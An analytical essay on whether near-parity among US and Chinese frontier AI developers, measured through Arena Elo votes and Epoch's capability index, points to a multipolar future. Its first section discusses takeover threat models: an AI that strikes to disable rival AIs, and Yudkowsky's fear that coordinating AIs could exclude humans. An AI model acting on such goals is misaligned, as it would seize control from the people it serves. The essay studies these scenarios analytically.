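# Near-Parity Among General AI Models and the Case for a Multipolar Future

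## The argument from near-parity and the terms it needs

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that a developer trains on large amounts of text and other data, and that people can use for many different tasks, such as writing software, translating or answering medical questions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Several companies in the United States and China compete to build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *Near-parity* means that several developers' best general-purpose models differ little in overall capability.

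Near-parity bears on an older question about whether power will end up with one actor or stay with several if AI becomes far more capable than people. A close race seems to favour several, since a developer that is barely ahead looks badly placed to take over the world. But this inference depends on different kinds of claims, and some of its terms, especially "parity", have more than one meaning.

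### One power or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who wrote a draft paper on the question, call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so by cooperating or fighting. LessWrong's wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a looser definition, in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This suits the question better because a government or company might also hold power through AI. Here, a *multipolar outcome* is a world in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can impose its will on all the others. A *unipolar outcome* is a world in which one actor, human or AI, gains lasting control over the rest.

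The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, "singleton", for the unipolar end of the range. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, or a set of values on which all advanced cultures converge. A singleton may contain many agents who pursue their own ends, as a democratic state does. The existence of many AI systems is therefore weak evidence of a multipolar outcome. One would also have to know whether anything above them settles their disputes.

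People disagree about which outcome to hope for. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar one. If each new AI had a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, they argue, a single victorious AI would have only that chance of being on humanity's side, whereas about ten per cent of a large population of AIs would be. They concede that the preference could reverse if many AIs meant endless war with humans as bystanders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, finds the multipolar future abhorrent because actors who can all attack one another would waste vast resources on defence and deterrence. He said so in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later republished as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Both camps can ask whether near-parity leads to a multipolar outcome.

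### Decisive strategic advantage and takeoff speed

The usual path to a unipolar outcome is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve world domination, whether or not its holder uses it. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the period. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a state that can ruin its rivals does not dominate them if they can ruin it in return.

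The clause about use also matters, because an actor could be able to take over the world and choose not to. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines a project that gives its AI the right goals and gains this ability, but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. Only one actor in that world would be capable of domination, even if daily life looked plural.

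It is hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a country held a decisive strategic advantage. One participant in the online reading group for *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) suggested that the United States may have had one just after it built the atomic bomb, if it had been willing to strike Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived losing a few cities as well. If people cannot agree on whether a nuclear monopoly was enough, an AI benchmark is unlikely to show how large a lead would be.

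*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" more narrowly, for the period that ends once an AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and can carry out an attack or a defence. That point could come before superintelligence. Estimates of takeoff speed vary widely. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. Even the "slow" takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected, as Kokotajlo reports it, would be something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

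Hanson argued that speed matters because a week is far shorter than one team's usual lead over another and far shorter than the time others need to react, so a rival three months behind would arrive too late. Commenting in KatjaGrace's reading group, Christiano similarly agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Near-parity is thus most reassuring if takeoff is slow, although Kokotajlo disputes even that, arguing that a lead of fixed length is worth more when progress is faster.

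### The older argument from specialization

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued from *specialization* rather than near-parity among general models. He expected a division of labour in which different AI systems are good at different things and depend on one another. He thought futurists habitually imagine self-sufficient units, such as a space colony that needs nothing from Earth, a factory in a box, or a small team whose AI outgrows the world economy, when real progress in one place draws on progress everywhere else. He had made a related point in a 2006 mailing-list reply (Hanson, in *Two draft papers*). People share ideas far more easily within their own heads than with each other, he argued, yet most innovation comes from ideas shared between people, because any single mind innovates so slowly relative to the whole economy. An isolated AI would need an enormous advantage to be an exception.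 Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* gave a more technical version of this picture, in which advanced AI consists of many services, each built for a bounded task, and no single agent has to do everything.

The frontier models of the 2020s don't fit this picture well, because one model writes code, drafts contracts and explains chemistry, and its developer need not buy those abilities from a competitor. The argument from near-parity allows for such general models and bases plurality on there being several of about the same strength. Hanson had listed factors behind both arguments in a single post on what determines how far the best competitor pulls away from the rest. Interdependence and separate niches reduce this gap, and they belong to the specialization argument. Leaks of information and shared standards also reduce it by letting rivals copy the best design, and a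 larger number of competitors shrinks the margin between the best and the second best. These last three factors favour near-parity.

Hanson noted that where firms supply one another, a winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains. By the same logic, a winner that destroyed its suppliers would hurt itself. Replacing this argument with the one from near-parity loses that reason for restraint. Developers of interchangeable models do not need one another, so only a balance of strength can protect them.

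### The argument in four steps

Kokotajlo disputed a view he had heard several times, that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, that there will always be other AIs "only slightly less powerful" than the leader, and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front. Applied to today's developers, that view runs as follows.

1. Several independent developers have general models of similar capability.
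2. This similarity will last while AI improves rapidly.
3. Actors with similar models cannot dominate one another.
4. So the outcome is multipolar.

Researchers can settle most of step 1 by measurement. They compare models using user votes, scores on sets of test problems, and tests run by government institutes. Independence needs a separate check, because a follower may keep up by *distillation*, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Its position may then depend on continued access to the leader's work.

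Step 2 is a forecast, so a table of current scores cannot establish it. It needs an account of why followers have kept up and whether those causes would persist at a faster pace. Yudkowsky distinguished three possible landscapes in the debate. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody gains a dominant lead, even if the competitors share nothing. It may be steeper, so that a leader who keeps secrets comes to dominate but a leader who shares does not. Or it may contain cliffs, where one further discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world, regardless of what everyone had shared before. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the third category. Hanson answered that such an exceptional claim needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet heard one. A close race on a given date is compatible with all three landscapes, so it is weak evidence that the race will stay close.

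Evidence for step 3 would have to come from the study of conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of an AI that wants to disable its rivals before they can stop it. In their model the outcome is unipolar whenever

attack time < time lag + defence time,

where attack time is how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long the second AI needs to protect itself. Take invented figures and let the two AIs appear on the same day, so that the lag is zero. If an attack takes ten days and a defence thirty, the attacker still wins. If an attack takes thirty days and a defence ten, the second AI survives so long as it lags by less than twenty days. Perfect parity is thus no protection where attack is quicker than defence, and a moderate lag is harmless where defence is much quicker. The model assumes an AI that strikes as soon as it can,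 which is a strong assumption about motives, but step 3 as written makes no exception for such an actor.

Step 4 holds only if the actors in step 3 remain separate and nothing besides the models (such as chips, money or armed forces) gives one of them control of the rest. Establishing these conditions requires political and economic evidence, so step 4 is not purely a deduction, though it looks like one.

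This kind of argument is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give all three together about 51 per cent. If any of these steps fails, the world might still become multipolar, but not because of near-parity.

### Three meanings of parity

Two developers can be close in one respect and far apart in another. The *level gap* is the difference in score or capability between their best models on the same date. The *time lag* is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. A model's *capability profile* is its pattern of relative strengths across tasks, apart from its overall level.

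The level gap between two models can grow while the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose, for example, that capability means the number of standard tasks a model completes in a day, that the leader's number doubles every year, and that the follower always reaches the leader's number exactly twelve months later.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 months |
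| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 12 months |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 12 months |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 12 months |

The follower is no further behind in time, but the level gap has grown eightfold. The leader's level stays at twice the follower's, so the gap would also be constant on a logarithmic scale.

A test with a maximum score of 100 can create the opposite illusion. If the leader scores 96, 98 and 99 in three successive years and the follower scores 92, 96 and 98, the gap falls from four points to two to one, although the follower is still a full year behind. Much published evidence of "convergence" could have this form, so one has to check in each case whether the top scores were already close to the maximum.

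The relevant measure of a lead depends on how an actor could use it. The time lag determines how long the leader alone has a given capability, and the level gap indicates how much the leader can do at a given moment that the follower cannot. A claim that the leader could dominate has to account for both.

Models can be equal in overall level but have different strengths. Among Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover was whether a single "smarts" parameter really summarizes most of what diverse AIs can do. If one model scores 90 in programming and 50 in biology, and another has the reverse scores, both average 70, but neither can substitute for the other. If finding flaws in software were the decisive ability in a conflict, the owner of the model that is better at biology would be at a disadvantage despite the equal averages. Marked differences in strengths would also restore some of the mutual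 dependence that the specialization argument relied on, whereas models with the same strengths leave only the balance of power.

### What counts as a pole

A *pole* is one of the independent actors in a multipolar world, and it could be a company, a state or an AI system. Most measurements of near-parity compare companies, since companies train the models. Writers on national security count states. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes a race between "the free world" and authoritarian powers, China in particular, in which superintelligence gives a decisive economic and military advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count the AI systems themselves, assuming that these systems pursue their own goals.

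The counts can differ widely. Five firms with equal models in one country would be five poles in a contest for customers, but they might be a single pole in a contest between states, because their government can regulate them, commandeer their computers or merge them. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would fail to nationalize a firm on the verge of running emulated human brains. If the five firms did count as one pole, near-parity among them would not be evidence about the balance between their country and another.

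The number of AI systems can be higher or lower than the number of poles. Yudkowsky feared even a takeoff spread over many AIs, because he expected them to coordinate easily and cut humans out of their own legal systems. On that view, a dozen equal models from a dozen companies could act as one power that excludes humanity. Conversely, rival governments could each run their own copy of an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, so a single model could serve several poles.

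## Evidence from human preference rankings

The most widely quoted evidence of near-parity comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types in a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. As of 22 November, Arena (2026) based its ranking of text models on about 9.2 million votes for 427 models. The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), brings the results to a wider public.

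### How votes become Elo scores

Arena converts the votes into *Elo scores*, ratings of the kind that chess players use, in which only differences between ratings have meaning. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model one number and adjusts all the numbers together until they match the recorded votes as closely as possible. If one model's score is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

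expected win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes between them. A model wins about 54 per cent with a 25-point lead, about 56 per cent with a 39-point lead (about five votes for every four its rival wins), 64 per cent with a 100-point lead and 91 per cent with a 400-point lead.

Roughly one in four votes involving the leading models must be a tie, because Arena's version of the ranking without ties has about a quarter fewer votes for each of them. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a model with a 39-point lead over another wins about 43 of every 100 votes between them, loses 32 and ties 25. Someone who tried both models on a handful of requests would struggle to tell which ranked higher.

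### Convergence up to 2025 and after

In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had an Elo score of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so OpenAI's would have won about 76 per cent of votes between them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that the gap between the first and tenth models had fallen from 11.9 per cent in the previous year's edition to 5.4 per cent in early 2025. Percentages of Elo scores are misleading, for reasons explained below, but 5.4 per cent was probably a little over 70 points, which would give the first model 60 per cent of votes against the tenth. On 22 November 2026 the gap was 26 points, which would give the first model 54 per cent.

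This measure counts models, though, and a developer can list several. Of the ten leading models in November, six came from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. Part of the narrowing may be because leading companies now enter more versions of their best models.

The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model avoids this problem. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the figure for May 2023, Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* gives the one for January 2024, and the later figures come from Stanford HAI and Arena. The values in the last column are calculated with the formula.

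| Date | US lead in Elo points | Expected US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
| January 2024 | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 23 or 5 | 53% or 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Mid-November 2026 | 39 | 56% |

February 2025 has two values because the two editions of the AI Index disagree, though both show the United States and China almost level. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* reports that the 2025 edition put the United States ahead of China by 1,385 to 1,362. The 2026 edition puts OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,400. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used scores that Arena had adjusted for style (such as the length and formatting of answers). That adjustment may explain the difference, as may later votes.

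Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but the American model is ahead in both of the dated comparisons HAI gives. The research group Epoch AI keeps a combined index of test scores, and every record-holder on it has been American.

The table shows a large convergence that ended around February 2025. Since then the gap has moved up and down without closing. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones followed a similar course, falling from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024 and then widening to 49 by March 2026. Extrapolating from the 2023 and 2024 trend would not have predicted either reversal.

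The AI Index also found convergence on fixed tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU (general knowledge), from 13.5 to 8.1 on MMMU (questions with images), from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH (competition mathematics) and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval (programming). Some of this narrowing may only reflect top scores nearing the tests' maximum, whereas Elo scores have no maximum.

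### The "2.7%" gap

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI described the difference as 2.7 per cent (39 divided by 1,464) and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

A percentage gap between scores is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. Elo scores have no such zero, and neither does the Celsius scale, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would become 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would become 8.4 per cent. In both cases, the American model's predicted share of votes would stay at about 56 per cent.

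Even the choice of denominator is arbitrary. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.4 per cent in one place and 3.3 per cent in another. Dividing by the lower score gives the first figure, and dividing by the higher score gives the second.

The press took the percentages at face value. Scientific American (2025) reported that the top model had scored "about 12% higher" than the tenth in early 2024. The Next Web (2026) cited gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points for 2023, then wrote that the United States now led on model performance "by less than three percentage points". The 2023 figures are differences in the share of test questions answered correctly, while the later figure is a percentage of an Elo score, so the two can't be compared directly. The American share of votes still fell strikingly, from about 85 per cent to 56 per cent, where 50 per cent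 would be equality.

### Were six developers within 25 points?

United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* places Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, so this would put the best Chinese model at most 25 points behind the leader, but the actual gap was 39 points.

The AI Index does not contain this contradiction. Stanford HAI wrote that *four* companies were within 25 points of each other, all of them American: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). The next sentence groups these four with Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) as the "top tier", which probably caused the misreading. The six span 79 points, enough for the first to win 61 per cent of votes against the last. The list omits ByteDance, although its score of 1,464 was the highest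 of any Chinese developer at the time.

The correction matters for anyone who counts states as poles, because the close cluster of March 2026 consisted entirely of American companies.

### Standings in November 2026

By mid-November the order had changed considerably. Arena gave the following scores for each developer's best model, with error margins.

| Developer | Country | Elo score | Points behind leader |
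|---|---|---|---|
| Google | US | 1,526 ± 10 | 0 |
| Meta | US | 1,511 ± 6 | 15 |
| Anthropic | US | 1,507 ± 6 | 19 |
| Moonshot | China | 1,487 ± 4 | 39 |
| OpenAI | US | 1,485 ± 4 | 41 |
| Alibaba | China | 1,484 ± 5 | 42 |
| Z.ai | China | 1,482 ± 5 | 44 |
| Xiaomi | China | 1,480 ± 9 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1,475 ± 6 | 51 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | 1,475 ± 5 | 51 |

On 22 November the best models of the top three companies were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527, Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,512 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,507. Meta had fallen far behind, at 1,335 in March, but recovered to second place within eight months. By this measure, the main gap was between these three American companies and all other developers, including OpenAI, which was level with a group of Chinese developers.

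The same scores look less like parity when converted into a time lag. Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking in March, and in November no Chinese model had yet matched its score of 1,503 points. Chinese developers were therefore more than eight months behind on this measure, even though the gap in scores implies that the top model would win only 56 per cent of votes against the best Chinese model. Both findings can hold because the top score had risen by only 24 points since March.

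I would be wrong to lean on that lag heavily, however, because OpenAI had not caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 either.

OpenAI added its flagship GPT-6 Astra to the ranking in September, and it is more likely that visitors do not reward what the company improved than that it made no progress in eight months. The scores also drift. Between March and November, xAI's best score fell from 1,495 to 1,475 and ByteDance's from 1,464 to 1,456, presumably because Arena withdrew some entries or re-estimated their scores.

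### What votes miss and what they catch

Voters respond to style as well as substance. Stanford HAI lists the order, length and manner of the answers as influences unrelated to accuracy. Arena's default ranking adjusts for style, which makes a large difference. One OpenAI model scored 1,457 in Arena's unadjusted ranking of late October and 1,485 in the adjusted ranking of mid-November. That 28-point difference is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four American companies in March. Without the adjustment, Anthropic also overtakes Meta, and Xiaomi replaces Moonshot as the top-ranked Chinese developer.

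Easy requests hide differences in ability because when both models answer correctly, voters can only choose on style or declare a tie. Suppose one model wins 80 per cent of votes on hard requests and 50 per cent on easy ones, and nine requests in ten are easy. It would win 53 per cent of votes overall, a lead of 21 Elo points, compared with 241 points on the hard requests alone.

Arena's mix of requests has changed somewhat since May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it converts into contests between two models. Arena reports that these chats contain longer and harder requests and more programming. It found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, and it corrected for both biases. But harder subjects do not always widen the gap between countries. In Arena's November rankings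 for software requests, the best Chinese model was only 20 points behind the leader, about half the gap on all requests.

Developers can also train towards the ranking. Stanford HAI cites evidence that extra data from Arena-style contests improves results on tests derived from Arena, and warns that companies may test model variants privately. If a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of five points, and releases the one with the highest score, luck alone will make that variant look about eight points better than it is. Later votes would correct this error, but they would not remove the advantage of a variant that suits Arena's visitors without being more capable. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialized variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, an accusation Meta disputed. The public Llama 4 now scores 1,327, below the company's older Llama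 3.1 at 1,336.

The case for the votes is that they measure what users notice. Visitors bring their own tasks, and Stanford HAI says the method captures aspects of quality that structured tests cannot. New requests arrive every day, so a developer can't simply train on the answers, whereas fixed tests can leak into training data. Fixed tests can also contain mistakes. A review cited by Stanford HAI found that up to 42 per cent of the questions in a widely used mathematics test were invalid.

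This defence is strong on whether customers could switch developers, where the votes do support near-parity, but much weaker on whether one developer could dominate the rest. A visitor who asks for help with a letter learns nothing about which model is better at breaking into computer networks or speeding up AI research, so a large lead in either could leave the Elo scores almost unchanged.

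## Evidence from combined benchmark indices

A *benchmark* is a set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks avoid one weakness of user votes because they score answers on correctness rather than pleasantness, but few stay useful for long because the best models soon answer almost every question. Several organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful of these for judging near-parity because it puts models from 2023 onwards on a single scale, which lets readers measure how far one model trails another in both score and time.

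### How the index puts different tests on one scale

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common. Epoch AI deals with this by estimating one number for every model, its capability, and two for every benchmark, its difficulty and how steeply scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form the relation is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s its steepness. Epoch fits all these numbers together so that the predicted scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Chains of shared tests do the linking. If models A and B took the same algebra test, and B and C took the same programming test, Epoch can compare A with C.

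The index draws on more than 50 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to be included. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. As with Elo, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch leaves out tests scored by Elo, which makes the index a fairly independent check on Arena's votes.

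The formula also shows how much a benchmark can hide differences between models near its maximum score, an effect called *saturation*. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.3, a model with an ECI of 140 would score 50 per cent, one with 150 would score 95 per cent, and one with 160 would score 99.8 per cent. Each 10-point rise in ECI represents an equal gain in capability, but the first adds 45 percentage points to the score and the second adds fewer than five.

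This probably explains some of the convergence that Stanford HAI reported for the end of 2024, when the American lead on the general-knowledge test MMLU had fallen to 0.3 percentage points. On Epoch's index, the lead was then nearly 10 points (142.7 for OpenAI's o1 against 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3), among the widest of the period. The two organisations may not have compared the same pair of models, but a gap that large would barely show on a test that both models had nearly mastered.

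An index's accuracy depends on its tests, and developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case their models would trail by more than the index suggests. Epoch also refits the index as results arrive, which can change a model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 in an edition from around the end of 2025 to 146.5 in the September 2026 edition, a shift equal to more than a month and a half of progress at the recent pace.

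### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI measures the lag between countries by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In practice, the lag is counted from the release of the matched American model. A Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it in March 2023. This was the longest lag Epoch recorded. The shortest was four months, and the average since 2023 was seven months.

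A lag of this kind is less exact than it looks because developers improve their models in jumps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, above OpenAI's o1-mini from four months earlier but below o1 from one month earlier. DeepSeek was therefore four months behind if one counts from o1-mini, the American model it had beaten, or one month behind if one counts from o1, the first to exceed its score.

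Epoch's average uses data up to around December 2025. The table below extends the comparison using later Epoch AI data, as of 1 September 2026. It shows when a Chinese model first equalled or exceeded each American record since September 2024, without the one-point tolerance.

| American record-holder | ECI | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
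| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | October 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
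| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

The average lag is six and a half months, close to Epoch's own figure. The table leaves out records that no Chinese model had yet matched, so its last few rows may make the lag seem to be shrinking. When the table ended in mid-August, for example, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which dated from March 2026, more than five months earlier. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which points to a similar lag.

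The level gap did not shrink either. It was 3 points when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and 7 to 10 points each time a Chinese company set a new national record in the spring of 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cut it to 5 in July. One reason the gap could grow while the lag held steady is that the leaders began improving faster. Epoch finds that records rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. A lag of six and a half months would amount to a gap of about 3 points at the old pace and 7 to 8 at the new one.

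### Open-weight models: eight points or four months

The lag between open and closed models reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is shorter than the lag between Chinese and American models. The two should be similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed. Open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in an Epoch analysis of October 2025. The average gap in level was 8 points.

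These figures are inconsistent at the usual rate of progress. At 14 points a year, four months of progress adds fewer than 5 points, and an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The leaders' unusually fast progress that winter explains much of the discrepancy. Between October 2025 and April 2026 the record rose from 150.3 to 161.7, or 21 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about four and a half months. A sudden jump can also create a large gap in points with little lag in time. If a leader goes from 152 to 160 today, a follower at 152 is immediately 8 points behind but has almost no lag.

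Even so, four months looks low. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 set open-weight records in January and April 2026, and closed models had first exceeded their scores between five and six months earlier. Counting instead from the release of the last closed record-holder each model had beaten gives lags of nearly eight months and just over six. Half a year is therefore a safer round figure, and it agrees with the Chinese lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index at six to seven months.

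### Who has held the lead

Within the United States, the race looks much closer. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, after GPT-4 had led for almost a year, and half of them held the lead for about seven weeks or less. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the lead stays with the same company when it replaces its own best model.

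Epoch's September table also has 17 record-holders after GPT-4. Only nine of them took the lead from a different developer. In the other eight cases OpenAI overtook itself. Grouping consecutive models from the same company gives this sequence:

| Leading developer | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
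| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading on 1 September | 84 or more |

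From February 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI led for 80 per cent of the time, Anthropic for 15 per cent and Google for 5 per cent. No other company led on any day. The lead did change hands, but mostly because rivals briefly overtook OpenAI. This record gives little support to the idea that near-parity produces many interchangeable leaders.

Some of the nine changes are also doubtful. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, both within the one-point margin that Epoch treats as a tie when it compares countries. ProPakistani reported the June 2026 result as 161 to 160 in Anthropic's favour. In the data behind Epoch's count of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0, so refitting the index was enough to change which company led.

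The arrival of reasoning models is the most telling episode for near-parity. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points more than any other company's best model, about half a year of progress at the new pace. DeepSeek cut that lead to 3 points in January, Anthropic cut it to less than 1 in February, and Google overtook OpenAI at the end of March. The new method gave OpenAI a large initial lead, but rivals erased it within three and a half months. One case is not enough to conclude that they would catch up as quickly after a larger jump.

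### Standings in the second half of 2026

In mid-August 2026 the eight developers with the highest scores in Epoch's table stood as follows.

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI | Points behind leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
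| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level. Six companies, three American and three Chinese, followed within about 2 points of one another. The American lead over China was the lead of two companies over everyone else. A small American group also led in Arena's votes, but it included Google and Meta rather than OpenAI.

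Google has since moved up. According to Mantell and Stewart, its Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by 23 October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Epoch's trend line had pointed to 168 for that week, with 174 at the very edge of its 90 per cent range. Just over a week later, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score. Argon was then 8 points behind both. Measured in time, its lag was much smaller than 8 points would normally imply, because Fable 5.1, which had the same score as Argon, had been Anthropic's strongest model as recently as early September.

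Kimi K3's July score is 17 points below the new record, which was set by an autumn model. Chinese companies have released newer models since July, including Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, so 17 points would overstate how far they trail the leaders.

A second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how much a gap can depend on the choice of tests. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 60 on this index in August, compared with 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 also cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5, so on these figures a customer would have had little reason to pay for Opus 5.

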